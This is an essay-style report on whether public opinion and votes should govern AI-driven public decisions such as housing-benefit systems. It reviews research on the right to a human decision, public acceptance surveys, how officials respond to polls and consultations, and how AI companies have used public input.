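Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. In the United States, the White House said in a 2022 blueprint that people should be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a human "where appropriate", according to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. The word "solely" weakens the European right because it leaves room to argue about whether a five-minute check like Nevada's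 would be enough human involvement.

Huq considers four justifications for a right to a human decision and rejects them all:

- Humans are not generally more accurate. On tasks that both can do, machines tend to make fewer mistakes, and studies of probation officers found that their overrides made a risk assessment less accurate.
- A human hearing does not always respect people more. Claimants may find it humiliating to have a powerful stranger go through their failings in a hurry.
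- Governments take many decisions without giving reasons, so the lack of reasons is not peculiar to machines.
- Machines may concentrate power in governments and large companies, but a right that scattered individuals have to use one by one will do little to change that.

Catherine Taylor's case seems to call for an appeal to a human, because Taylor had information the machine lacked. Huq replies that wealth, education and social class influence who appeals, and that some people who appeal don't qualify. Huq calls those who don't qualify "Elizabeth Taylors" and doubts that officials could reliably tell them from the Catherines. If the records are wrong, Huq would correct them for everybody instead of case by case. Huq would give people an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a human one. At a minimum, the system making that decision would have to meet industry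 standards and not have been trained on flawed data.

Others have also argued against the right to a human decision. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right has failed in every aim, from accuracy to dignity, and calls for other legal ways to strengthen people's agency. Cary Coglianese, who reviewed Huq's article for The Regulatory Review, expects that people may one day demand a right to a machine's decision. Coglianese notes that eBay settles some disputes between buyers and sellers automatically, and that customers who have used the service are more likely to return than those who never had a dispute.

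But Huq's case against appeals relies heavily on counting errors, and errors are not all equally bad. Suppose the benefit system refuses 1,000 claims, and 100 of those refusals are wrong. Sixty of the wrongly refused tenants appeal, and so do 240 people who don't qualify. The officials who hear the appeals get three in four right. They restore 45 valid claims and let through 60 invalid ones, so the number of mistakes rises from 100 to 115. If a wrongful payment counts as 1 unit of harm and a wrongful refusal as 9, however, the total harm falls from 900 units to

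(55 × 9) + (60 × 1) = 555.

Leaving aside the cost of the officials, the appeals increase the total number of mistakes but still prevent more than a third of the harm. If both kinds of mistake were equally bad, the appeals would have done more harm than good. The case for human review therefore depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake is, a value judgement that a survey or an assembly could supply.

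Huq's answer to Taylor is also hard to accept. Huq says that a mistake alone does not establish a legal or moral wrong, and that the test is whether the whole system was flawed. Criminal courts tolerate some wrongful convictions, but they also allow appeals. A tenant who meets the conditions in the benefit law is owed the money even if the system is accurate on average. An audit might show that one refusal in ten is wrong without identifying which ones.

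*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right to contest AI decisions alongside system-wide regulation. The right is modeled on due process, the American guarantee of fair procedure. Contesting a decision is different from having a human make it. For example, a tenant whose application was refused by a machine might only need to learn which record caused the refusal and correct it, after which the same machine could decide again.

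Individual appeals still can't help people who don't know the system made a mistake. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) calls for ways to collectively contest decisions that do not serve the public interest. A tenants' association could then challenge the faulty database for everyone affected.

The public can still take part in all four jobs, but these arguments limit what a vote can do in each. Voters could set the refusal threshold but couldn't abolish appeals or approve a system that breaches basic rights. They could vote to take decisions back from the AI, but a wrongly refused tenant shouldn't have to wait for that vote. Even Huq would not leave the aims to a machine, because the case for machine decisions excludes decisions with an ethical element.

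### If the results are good

*A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (Sætra, 2020) considers whether AI should take over much of the work of politicians, an idea that appeals to sizeable minorities in some European surveys. The argument is that once a society has settled its fundamental values, it should carry out the policies that serve them best, and should let AI choose those policies if AI can find better ones than people can. As an example of what might be possible, Sætra cites the AI Economist, a project that uses simulations to look for tax policies that would raise productivity and reduce inequality.

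Sætra considers five objections to letting AI make policy: that people need political activity to flourish, that government without participation is not legitimate, that machines should not decide matters affecting people's lives, that nobody could follow the machine's reasoning, and that nobody would be accountable. Sætra concludes that none of these rules it out as long as humans control society's direction and basic goals, and there are mechanisms for control and backup. Sætra also assumes that the AI makes better policy.

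One reply is that voters would get better results than a machine or a panel of experts. Condorcet's jury theorem gives this some support. If 101 voters each have a 60 per cent chance of being right, independently of one another, their majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If each has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority will be right about 2 per cent of the time. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, note that real voters are rarely independent and that the theorem could also support a panel of experts. The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer.

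König and Wenzelburger reject that assumption for the most important political decisions. They distinguish choosing a goal from choosing the means to it. A machine can learn to predict which borrowers will default because past loans provide a "ground truth", a record of who repaid and who didn't. No such record shows which abortion law was correct. Algorithms can therefore help when the goal is clear and stable and similar decisions come up often. Some Danish municipalities, for example, use them to predict which areas will need more care for the elderly. But the political process exists largely to find out what the goals should be, and an algorithm can't do that by optimising a goal somebody has already given it.

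The housing-benefit system is a reasonable use of AI because estimating whether a claim is valid is a choice of means. Setting rent ceilings is only partly a choice of means. A model could predict how many tenants each ceiling would keep in their homes and how much it would cost, but not whether the result is worth the money.

Sætra already leaves the basic goals to humans, so the two positions are closer than they look. The remaining question is whether anyone can separate goals from means in practice. König and Wenzelburger concede that value questions arise again when engineers decide precisely what to optimise and what counts as acceptable performance. Suppose parliament tells the ministry to make payments accurate. Engineers might measure accuracy by the share of claims or the share of money that the system handles correctly. A system that optimises the share of money can score very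 well while making many mistakes on small claims. Voters who had approved the goal of accuracy would not have chosen between these measures, and most would never hear of them.

Good results also can't justify the goal by which people judge them. Steingrüber and Baum call this a justificatory gap. The ministry could defend imposing its values on everyone if it could prove them correct, but it can't, because reasonable people disagree about values and even about whether one correct set exists. Democratic procedures are meant to fill the gap by giving those affected a say. Steingrüber and Baum doubt that either experts or the public should decide alone. In one combination they describe, which would suit a benefit system, the public would say which considerations matter and experts would add any that people had missed.

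On the results-based view, the public should help set the aims but not choose the means, such as which statistical method best predicts invalid claims. Approving a system for a narrow task might be a technical matter, but letting AI make policy would change who governs, which is a choice about society's direction. Performance figures would be better than opinion polls for monitoring the system because, as König and Wenzelburger note, people may be dissatisfied with a real improvement if it comes from a party they dislike. People must still be able to take decisions back from the system, both because Sætra's conditions include control and backup and because people's goals change. A system still pursuing the goals of ten years ago could have excellent figures without doing what anyone now wants.

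## Whether people accept decisions made by AI

Good results will be enough to win acceptance for the housing-benefit system only if people judge decisions solely by their outcomes. If people also want a say, the ministry needs to give them one through a survey, an assembly or a vote, and better accuracy won't replace it.

Most of the evidence comes from surveys in which people rate an imagined decision. What they accept in a survey may differ from what people accept when a real decision affects them, such as a tenant whose application has been refused.

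### One budget, three decision-makers

Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, measured input, process and output legitimacy in one experiment. In April 2019 they gave 572 members of a German survey panel a short text about the European Union's annual budget and the same pie chart of the amounts for each policy area. One group read that EU politicians decide the budget, as they do in reality. A second group read that an AI system might decide it alone, and a third that an AI system might propose it for the politicians to pass.

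The table compares the two AI versions with the politicians-only version, in points on a scale from 1 to 5.

| What people rated | AI proposes, politicians pass it | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens had a say (input) | 0.26 lower | 0.49 lower |
| The process was fair and appropriate | No clear difference | 0.35 lower |
| The budget will reach its goals (output) | No clear difference | 0.22 lower |
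| I accept the decision and agree with it (output) | No clear difference | 0.35 lower |

People thought the same budget less likely to reach its goals when AI alone had set it, although Starke and Lünich had expected them to rate AI above politicians on this measure. The difference is small, but it suggests that good results may not win people over, because people seem to judge results partly by who produced them.

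Having politicians pass the AI's proposal brought every rating except the first back to the normal level. People still saw this version as largely automated, rating it 4.16 out of 5 for automation, compared with 4.52 for AI alone. If the politicians normally passed whatever the AI proposed, this arrangement would count as AI decision-making. A ministry could therefore gain acceptance without giving anyone real control, by having an official sign whatever the system produces, as Nevada planned to do with its five-minute rulings.

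The panel's members were volunteers, about six in ten had a degree, and they answered more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. They also had little influence to lose, since even the politicians-only version scored 1.90 out of 5 for giving citizens a say. None of the three versions gave citizens a new say, so the experiment did not test whether a vote would have made the AI's budget more acceptable.

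### Advice and replacement

A survey in Britain and Japan in November 2024 asked about a wider range of tasks. *Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) analyses the answers about parliament from 990 people in Britain and 2,117 in Japan. *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) covers the work of officials, with almost the same numbers of people. The table gives average support on a scale from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely").

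| Use of AI | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Simple routine tasks in public administration | 2.72 | 3.08 |
| Complex tasks in public administration | 2.23 | 2.75 |
| Helping members of parliament make better decisions | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| AI or robots taking decisions for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

In both countries, people preferred AI that advises politicians to AI that replaces them. The difference was much larger in Britain, where nearly four in five rejected replacement outright. But even advice was unpopular, and almost half of the British respondents did not support it at all. Only one figure in the table, the Japanese average for simple routine tasks, is above the midpoint of 3.

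The British and Japanese survey seems inconsistent with the German experiment, in which AI advice scored as well as politicians alone. The likely reason is that the German experiment compared AI advice with EU politicians, who did not score well, while the survey offered no comparison. So people clearly prefer AI advising politicians to AI replacing them, but whether they accept AI advice depends on the alternative. The word "robots" may also have lowered support for replacement.

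The housing-benefit system falls between the first two rows. Paying a tenant whose papers are in order is a routine task, but refusing a tenant with irregular earnings and a missing payslip is complex. A law that let the system approve claims and left refusals to officials would fit these opinions better than full automation.

People were generally more open to AI in administration if they trusted the government and less open if they were afraid of AI. Believing that AI has many beneficial uses predicted support especially strongly. Pickering and colleagues also cite a British experiment on public services in which accuracy, transparency and an accessible way to appeal increased support, while the involvement of private companies reduced it. This suggests that a fair procedure can win some acceptance without a vote.

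*Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government* (König, 2022) examines whether people's idea of democracy affects their view of AI. It surveyed a representative German online panel about AI in public administration, AI that assists political decisions and AI that replaces political decision-making. Respondents were sceptical overall. Those most committed to liberal democracy, which König defines by competing views and the continuing right to contest decisions, were more opposed than others, but only to AI in high-level politics.

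König found no link between accepting decisions made by AI and wanting experts to rule. Acceptance was higher only among people who think any arrangement is fine as long as it satisfies what people want. Asimov's Multivac, which infers everyone's wishes and then decides, would suit them. People committed to liberal democracy would miss the chance to argue with it, even if it produced better results.

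König cites research showing that people favour having experts design and carry out policies, but not make the final decision. Some of the resistance to decisions made by AI may therefore come from wanting an elected politician to decide, whether the adviser is a human expert or an AI.

### When the other party is in charge

Support for AI also depends on which humans it would replace. In the summer of 2024, *Ad Machina* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025) asked about 2,500 Americans whether AI should set the base interest rate in place of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Donald Trump, a Republican, had appointed the bank's chair at the time, Jerome Powell, and Joe Biden, a Democrat, had reappointed him, so the survey could truthfully describe Powell as either party's choice.

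Support for AI was higher when people read that a president from the other party had appointed Powell. Support rose by more than 45 per cent among those who changed their view of Powell because of this information. DiGiuseppe and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that AI can seem less partisan than a political opponent.

In a separate American experiment about public officials, members of racial minorities similarly preferred an official from a minority to AI, but had no clear preference between AI and an official from another group.

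Voters' opinions of politicians complicate any vote on AI. A referendum on an AI housing-benefit system, for example, could turn into a vote on the minister in charge. Voters who chose the AI to keep an opponent from making the decisions might want a human back once their own party won. A second vote under a different government would help show whether they had approved of the AI or only disliked the minister.

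People may also choose an algorithm and then dislike its decisions. *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) reports an online experiment about redistributing money between people. Contrary to earlier research, most participants preferred an algorithm to a human as the decision-maker. Yet they rated the decisions made by humans more highly. A government that held a vote only before introducing a system would miss this reaction.

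### Headlines and elections

The most quoted figures suggest that many people would welcome rule by AI. In 2019, IE University in Spain found that 25 per cent of Europeans were somewhat or totally in favour of letting AI make important decisions about running their country. Its 2021 survey seemed to show much more support, with about half of Europeans in favour of giving parliamentary seats to AI. Support ranged from about 45 per cent in Germany and the Netherlands to 65 per cent in Spain.

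The second figure comes from a different question, so it does not show that support doubled in two years. As König points out, respondents were asked whether they wanted to reduce the number of national parliamentarians and give those seats to an AI. Someone who was fed up with politicians could say yes because of the first half without thinking much about the second. The question has the same fault as California's Proposition 25, which made voters judge bail and algorithms together.

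Voters have had few chances to elect an AI, and they have turned it down each time. In 2018 Michihito Matsuda put forward a humanoid robot for mayor of Tama, on the outskirts of Tokyo, promising that it would listen to residents' requests and evaluate them. In 2024 a candidate called AI Steve stood for the British parliament in Brighton. The same year Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, with an AI assistant called VIC to help with the job. OpenAI cut off Miller's access to ChatGPT during the campaign for breaking its rules.

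These defeats are weak evidence too, because outsiders without a major party's backing usually lose, and a voter might have liked the idea of an AI mayor but not the person promoting it. To separate opposition to the AI from opposition to the candidate, researchers would have to compare support for the same candidate with and without the AI. Still, if half of the electorate really wanted AI in parliament, established parties would probably be competing for those votes.

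In September 2025, Albania's government appointed an AI system, Diella, as a minister to reduce corruption in public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. The appointment came after that year's parliamentary election, so voters had not judged it at the polls. Diella's appeal is that a machine seems impartial, which is the appeal DiGiuseppe and colleagues tested.

People build and run AI systems, so citizens who welcomed Diella as an incorruptible minister would still have had to trust the officials at the state agency that created it. By early 2026, investigators were looking into alleged manipulation of contracts at that agency, and its director and deputy director were under house arrest, though they had not been charged.

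### Working for an algorithm

Supporters of AI often expect people to accept it once they are used to it. A field experiment in the United States gave workers direct experience of an algorithm with power over them. In February 2023, researchers invited 2,375 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to do what looked like ordinary paid work. Of these, 1,502 completed the last of three surveys.

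The experiment went as follows:

1. Workers said whether they would support using an algorithm instead of a human for public decisions such as granting parole, allocating food stamps and sending out police patrols.
2. The employer described two further jobs, one paying $1 and a more prestigious one paying $3.
3. Three days later, workers learned which job they had got, and whether an algorithm or a named member of staff had decided. In fact the researchers had assigned the jobs at random, and the work was identical.
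4. The work was to rate eight comments by experts. Some workers received mostly favourable comments about AI, some mostly unfavourable ones, and the rest comments about fashion.
5. Four to seven days later, an apparently unrelated employer asked them about public decisions again.

Having an algorithm for a boss made no detectable difference to workers' opinions about AI in government, even among those the algorithm had denied the better job. But it did make them less satisfied with their assignment, and they put less effort into the work.

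Many people who complained about their assignment blamed whoever had made it. One wrote that an algorithm "doesn't know me personally", and another said of a supposed human manager, "Daniel is clueless about me". People may dislike being judged by an AI partly because it is a stranger to them.

The comments had more effect than the boss. Workers who read favourable comments about AI were slightly more supportive of its use in public decisions several days later. People also changed their minds when the information contradicted their earlier views.

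Tenants may therefore not come to approve of the housing-benefit system by dealing with it, although one small job is a poor substitute for years of monthly payments. A survey of opinions about AI in government could also miss resentment among the people the AI affects. People who learn about AI do reconsider, which is some encouragement for advocates of deliberation. But eight comments, seven of them on the same side, were enough to change opinions, so whoever writes the briefing for an assembly has considerable influence over the result.

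### Accepting a loss

Any vote on an AI system will leave some people on the losing side. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hearing from others makes losing easier to accept. In the study, 181 Americans voted on three proposals about work: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and a strong preference for domestic over foreign applicants. Each participant saw the decision go against their vote.

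Before voting, about half of the participants had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI system about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half of all participants saw a chart of other people's likely positions, which a language model had predicted from those people's interviews. Participants who saw the chart had to open at least three of these people's profiles, where they could read about experiences behind the opinions and hear them in the person's own voice. This created four groups: interview only, chart only, both and neither.

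Among people who had not had the interview, seeing the chart raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. It also raised willingness to comply with the decision by about 0.34 standard deviations, though this estimate is uncertain (90 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64). Their support for the policies hardly changed. They still disagreed with the result but trusted it more, as losers' consent requires.

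The interview did less. It made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but had no significant effect on their trust in the outcome or their willingness to comply. It also seemed to weaken the benefit of the chart. Among people who had been through the interview, seeing the chart raised trust by only

0.71 − 0.53 = 0.18 standard deviations.

Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested in the process and so reacted worse when it went against them. Asking the public at length for their views and then deciding against them may therefore gain little trust. The experiment was small and its estimate is uncertain, but it suggests that a ministry should put at least as much work into explaining a result as into collecting opinions.

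The researchers chose which profiles each person saw so that the chart would match the announced result. The experiment therefore raised trust in a result they had fixed in advance. A ministry could do the same with real tenants' voices, so a rise in trust does not prove that a process deserves it. Participants also had nothing real to lose, since no employer was going to change anyone's wages.

AI conducted the interviews and predicted people's opinions, but the announced decisions were supposed to follow the majority vote. The study therefore did not test AI decision-making either.

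### Would a vote make an AI decision more acceptable?

Almost nobody has tested this directly, and the closest experiment is about oversight. In *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 978 people in China to imagine that an AI system calculates their welfare payment, staff confirm it, and a supervisory group oversees the process. The scenarios varied whether the group was made up of political leaders, experts or ordinary citizens, and whether the AI system, its developers or the officials who operate it had to answer to the group. Each person rated three of the nine combinations.

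People trusted the decision most when citizens supervised the system. On a seven-point scale, trust was 0.12 points higher than when political leaders supervised it and 0.18 points higher than when experts did. These differences are statistically significant but tiny. Holding officials responsible for the system, instead of its developers, raised trust by 0.30 points. Making clear who is responsible may therefore increase acceptance more than having citizens supervise.

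Wang and colleagues had expected experts to do better than citizens, and suspect that Chinese respondents saw experts as close to the government. The result might differ in other countries. Every version had a supervisory group, so the experiment can't show how much trust would fall without one. A citizens' group that supervises a system also gives most people no more say than they had before.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) compares two ways of consulting people about an AI's values. Participants either described their own values or voted on statements in Polis, as the Americans who wrote rules for Claude had done. Those who described their values gave better ratings on several measures of legitimacy, such as whether their contributions captured what they cared about. How an organiser consults people can therefore affect whether they feel represented. But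 participants rated the consultation and its written result, and nobody asked them to accept a decision by a model that followed that result.

Research on decisions made by humans is mixed. Weil and Hänggli Fricker (2023), in *How innovation in participation could increase legitimacy*, cite two studies in which people accepted a decision mainly because they liked the outcome. That favours the results-based view, although a result that one person likes is not necessarily a good one. They also cite evidence that whether people can take part in direct democracy affects the difference in satisfaction between winners and losers, so a vote might matter most to the people who lose it.

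Researchers could test this for AI by adapting an experiment that Weil and Hänggli Fricker designed around a Swiss municipality's budget. They varied whether the municipal executive or the citizens made the decision, and whether the project that won was the respondent's favourite or least favourite. A version for housing benefit would describe a new refusal threshold. It would vary whether an AI system or officials apply the threshold, whether voters approved it first, and whether the respondent likes it. With average acceptance in each group, the extra value of a vote for AI would be

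(AI with a vote − AI without a vote) − (officials with a vote − officials without a vote).

A positive answer would mean that a vote increases acceptance of an AI decision more than it does for a human one. An answer near zero would mean that AI decisions need votes no more than officials' decisions do. The answer could even be negative if people thought the government was using the vote to avoid responsibility for the AI's decision.

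Asking people to imagine these decisions would still leave out tenants who were actually refused. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) suggests a more practical test of legitimacy, which is whether people know where to find the rules and whom to petition to change them, and whether they can challenge decisions and sometimes win. If a ministry introduced its system after a local vote in some districts and without one in others, it could count how many refused tenants in each group knew about the rule, how many appealed, and how many accepted the refusal after losing.

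## Whether officials and AI companies act on public opinion

A refused tenant may know whom to petition, but that person must still be willing to change the rule. Polls, forums and most citizens' assemblies have the same weakness, because their results are advisory. If ministers and AI companies usually follow such advice, regular surveys could govern a benefit system without any new law, and binding votes would add little. If they usually ignore it, a weekend spent deliberating is wasted unless the law requires someone to act on the result. Whether politicians follow public opinion also matters to sceptics, because they rely on elections to keep politicians roughly in line with voters.

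### 306 issues in three countries

*Party Government and Policy Responsiveness* (Toshkov, Mäder and Rasmussen, 2018) tracked 306 proposed policy changes in Denmark, Germany and the United Kingdom, 102 in each. Each proposal came from a national poll, taken between 1998 and 2010, that asked whether people agreed with a specific change, such as introducing identity cards in the UK. The researchers recorded the percentage in favour, then searched legislative databases, government websites and newspaper archives to see whether the national government or parliament adopted the change within four years.

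Changes with majority support were adopted within four years 43 per cent of the time, and changes without it 33 per cent. After allowing for press coverage, the government's position and other factors, Toshkov and colleagues estimate that a rise in support from 50 to 60 per cent makes adoption about 2.1 percentage points more likely, a small but statistically significant effect.

| | Denmark | Germany | UK |
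|---|---|---|---|
| Policy matched majority opinion when the poll was taken | 41% | 48% | 41% |
| Policy matched majority opinion four years later | 61% | 51% | 50% |
| Extra chance of adoption for 10 points more support (no other factors considered) | 2.6 points | 1.6 points | 3 points |

In Germany and the UK, policy ended up matching majority opinion about half the time. Popularity seems to have affected policy most in the UK, but British governments changed so few of the policies that most of the mismatch remained. The estimates in the last row are too uncertain to rank the countries with confidence. The first row probably understates how often policy in general matched majority opinion, because pollsters seldom ask whether the government should do what it already does.

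For the German issues, the researchers also knew from press reports whether the governing parties backed each change. The parties' backing strongly predicted adoption, and once it was taken into account, public support added almost nothing to the prediction. This may mean that parties decide and the public hardly matters, or that parties back changes because they are popular, in which case the public had its influence earlier.

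Policy changes that newspapers covered more were more likely to go through, but the researchers found no sign that coverage made governments more attentive to public opinion. The threshold for refusing a housing benefit claim would rarely make the news.

### Officials' opinions of AI

*What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2021) surveyed a representative sample of 690 American local officials in October 2020. On average, the officials were close to neutral about self-driving cars and autonomous surgery. Those who had often used ride-hailing apps such as Uber before the pandemic were 23.5 per cent more supportive of self-driving cars than those who had not, and officials who used AI were more supportive of it in several other areas. Officials' opinions of a benefit system may therefore depend more on their own experience of technology than on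 claimants' experience.

Horowitz and Kahn add that officials and other elites influence public attitudes more often than they follow them. If so, agreement between officials and voters is weak evidence that the officials listened to voters.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports two further surveys, of 524 local policymakers in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Officials' support for regulating AI rose between the two surveys, which brought them closer to the public, most of whom favoured regulation in other polls. But the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, rather than public opinion, may have changed officials' minds. About half of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

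*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) also reports a survey from late 2021 and early 2022, in which 129 state legislators ranked seven groups by how much they would listen to them. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, and were somewhat more likely to want input from the public. Democrats gave more weight to academics, the federal government and international bodies. Only about 2 per cent of the legislators invited took part, and all these surveys were done when few officials had used a capable AI system.

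Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes a newer and even smaller survey, which 40 members of Ohio's legislature answered anonymously in March 2026. Most used AI in their own work. 38 per cent were undecided about whether the government should use it more, and only 3 per cent thought people should avoid AI altogether. Eight months later, voters in several Ohio towns banned large data centres. The legislators had answered different questions, so the results don't conflict, but the survey would have been little help in predicting the votes.

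Legislators sometimes act in the direction voters favour. Fortune (2026) reports that states were increasingly regulating AI by June 2026, six months after President Donald Trump warned them not to. Kristen Gonzalez, a Democratic state senator in New York, told Pluribus News that lawmakers "really have a mandate now" to use their power over AI. Congress, however, had stalled. According to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*, voters in political battlegrounds overwhelmingly favoured a new federal agency for AI and a government-designed safety test for AI models.

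### Officials' opinions of polls, assemblies and referenda

Almost 900 politicians surveyed in five countries considered direct contact with citizens and the traditional news media the most useful ways of finding out what the public thinks, and polls much less useful. This disadvantages the tenants whom the system wrongly refuses, who may never meet a minister and seldom appear in the newspapers.

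Political scientists distinguish delegates, who do what their voters want, from trustees, who use their own judgement. *As you wish?* (2025) finds that members of parliament are overwhelmingly trustees, even in the groups one would most expect to be delegates. A trustee can take a poll seriously and still vote against the majority, as many sceptics want representatives to do.

British politicians have similar reservations about assemblies. Carnegie UK's *Parliamentarians' perspectives on deliberative democracy* (2026) reports a late-2025 survey on deliberative democracy, which includes citizens' assemblies. The respondents were 100 members of the UK parliament and 103 members of the legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Of the members of the UK parliament, 35 per cent thought deliberative democracy would increase trust between the public and democratic institutions, 45 per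 cent thought it would duplicate their own work, and 36 per cent would not consider taking part. Only 21 per cent rated the UK government's capacity to adopt and act on the resulting recommendations at seven or more out of ten. Members of the other legislatures were generally more positive.

Their comments explain some of the resistance. One Labour member wrote of solving entrenched problems, "This is what we elect politicians to do." Others objected that the participants have no electoral mandate, that the process takes time and money, or that they had seen no example of it making things better. Some knew very little about deliberative democracy, and 31 per cent of the UK members had never heard of it before the survey. Politicians who had taken part in or observed such a process were less likely to think it duplicated their work, although those who were already sympathetic may have been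 more likely to attend.

An experiment in five other countries suggests that organisers could overcome some of this resistance. In early 2023, for *Which mini-publics do they favour?*, Ramis-Moyano, Lancha-Hernández and Pasadas-del-Amo (2025) showed three pairs of imaginary assemblies with randomly combined features to 716 elected representatives in France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Poland. From each pair, the politicians chose one to fund in their municipality and one to fund for the European Union.

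In the survey, politicians were more than ten percentage points more likely to choose an assembly if its members included politicians. Whether its recommendations were binding had no detectable effect on their choice at the local level, but they were less likely to choose binding assemblies at the European level. The local result was unexpected because earlier studies had found that politicians prefer advisory assemblies to binding ones, and assemblies to referenda. Politicians may mind being left out more than losing power, although sitting in an assembly also gives them some power over the result. Choosing a binding assembly in a survey does not commit anyone to obeying it, and the response rate was only about 7 per cent.

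JCMS's *Consulting Citizens?* describes a group of politicians in the European Union who favour referenda called by those in power because they hope to control the question. This should worry supporters of binding votes. In the housing-benefit country, a minister with the same aim might ask voters whether they want "faster payments", and then treat a Yes as permission for automated refusals.

### What governments did with comments on AI

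Governments have already asked the public for comments on AI policy. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared three such consultations by listing everyone whose comments were public, then checking what each government did next. The American consultation was about whether developers should let anyone download an advanced model's weights, the numbers it learns in training.

| | Australia | Colombia | United States |
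|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | A national roadmap for AI | Openly available model weights |
| Open for comment | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 |
| Comments received | 510 | 73 | 326 |
| What the government did next | Published a response linking concerns to planned measures, and set up a temporary expert group | Published the final roadmap six days later, with the same structure and content as the draft | Published a report that mentioned the comments but did not show their influence |

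Aaronson and Moreno conclude that all three governments informed, consulted and acknowledged the public, but none was responsive, because none really changed its policy. Colombia's science ministry disagrees, and told them that its technical team had carefully analysed the comments and put relevant contributions into the final document, though the document doesn't identify any changes that came from the public.

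The verdict seems harsh on Australia, whose government responded to particular submissions and created the expert group after people called for specialised oversight. But the group lasted only until September 2024, and appointing experts is an easier concession than changing a rule.

Few people commented, and those who did were not representative of the public, so a government that followed every comment would still not have been following public opinion. Australia received about one comment for every 50,000 people, and the United States about one for every million. More than half of the Colombian respondents were academics. In the United States, the anonymous respondents strongly favoured open models, which shows that people with firm opinions took the trouble to write. A representative poll would have better measured what most Americans thought, if most of them had an opinion on the subject.

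The governments also made it hard to take part. The American notice had 52 sub-questions, and Colombia's announcement did not include the draft roadmap. Australia did more, holding roundtables and an online town hall. Its consultation also overlapped with a royal commission's report on Robodebt, a scheme that unlawfully used an automated system to claim back welfare payments. Aaronson and Moreno think the scandal may have encouraged people to respond.

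Being ignored may discourage people from responding next time. Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD survey in which only 32 per cent of people thought their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation.

### A promise in France

None of the three governments had promised to do what people asked. President Emmanuel Macron of France came close in 2019, when he set up the Citizens' Convention for Climate. Its 150 randomly chosen members were to propose fair ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Macron promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or directly into regulations.

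The members made 149 proposals in June 2020, and Macron rejected three of them within days, including a tax on dividends. A 2021 climate law weakened or left out many of the others. Macron also promised a referendum on adding environmental protection to the first article of the constitution, but it never took place because the two chambers of parliament could not agree on the wording. The government said it was carrying out most of the proposals in whole or in part. The members met in February 2021 to judge the government's response and gave it an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

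Landemore cites the convention as evidence that the procedures for running citizens' assemblies work, and asks governments to commit to acting on the results. The French case shows that such a commitment may mean little when the person who made it also decides whether he has kept it. Still, the convention led to legislation, which is more than most consultations achieve. Parliament also had a reasonable claim to amend the proposals, since voters had elected its members but not the convention's.

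### What the companies did next

AI companies are even freer than governments to ignore public opinion, because the public can't vote their managers out. The public has had some influence on the companies' rules, but always on terms the companies set.

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme chose its ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants. Landemore, who advised the programme, says that it "never amounted to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support". OpenAI's account is more favourable. When it published the teams' results in January 2024, it announced a new team to work on building public input into its models. In a 2025 consultation, participants did change the Model Spec, which guides the behaviour of models with hundreds of millions of users, though OpenAI decided which amendments to accept.

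In its documentation for Claude 3, released in March 2024, Anthropic also reported adding a principle on respect for disability rights from the experiment in which a thousand Americans wrote rules for Claude. This is direct evidence that public input reached a commercial product, but it was one principle out of dozens.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. Landemore says that a small internal team wrote it with comments from the model and a few outside experts, and that Claude's tens of millions of users had no say. Anthropic also says it consulted experts and earlier versions of Claude, and that it expects to keep revising the document.

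Anthropic might defend this by saying that its constitution is now a different kind of document. The 2023 constitution was a list of short principles, which members of the public could vote on one at a time. The new one is a long essay that explains how Claude should weigh considerations against each other, and a thousand people can't easily write an essay together. But they could still judge particular choices in it, such as when Claude should refuse a request, and Anthropic could publish its reasons when it rejects their view.

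### Limits that the laboratories would set

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

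The proposal seems to match what much of the public wants, since most American adults said in an AP-NORC poll that AI is developing too fast. But a company can agree with the public without giving it any control. Under the proposal, the laboratories would make the agreement, and the condition for passing a limit would be technical. The Statement on Superintelligence, by contrast, requires strong public buy-in as well as scientific agreement on safety.

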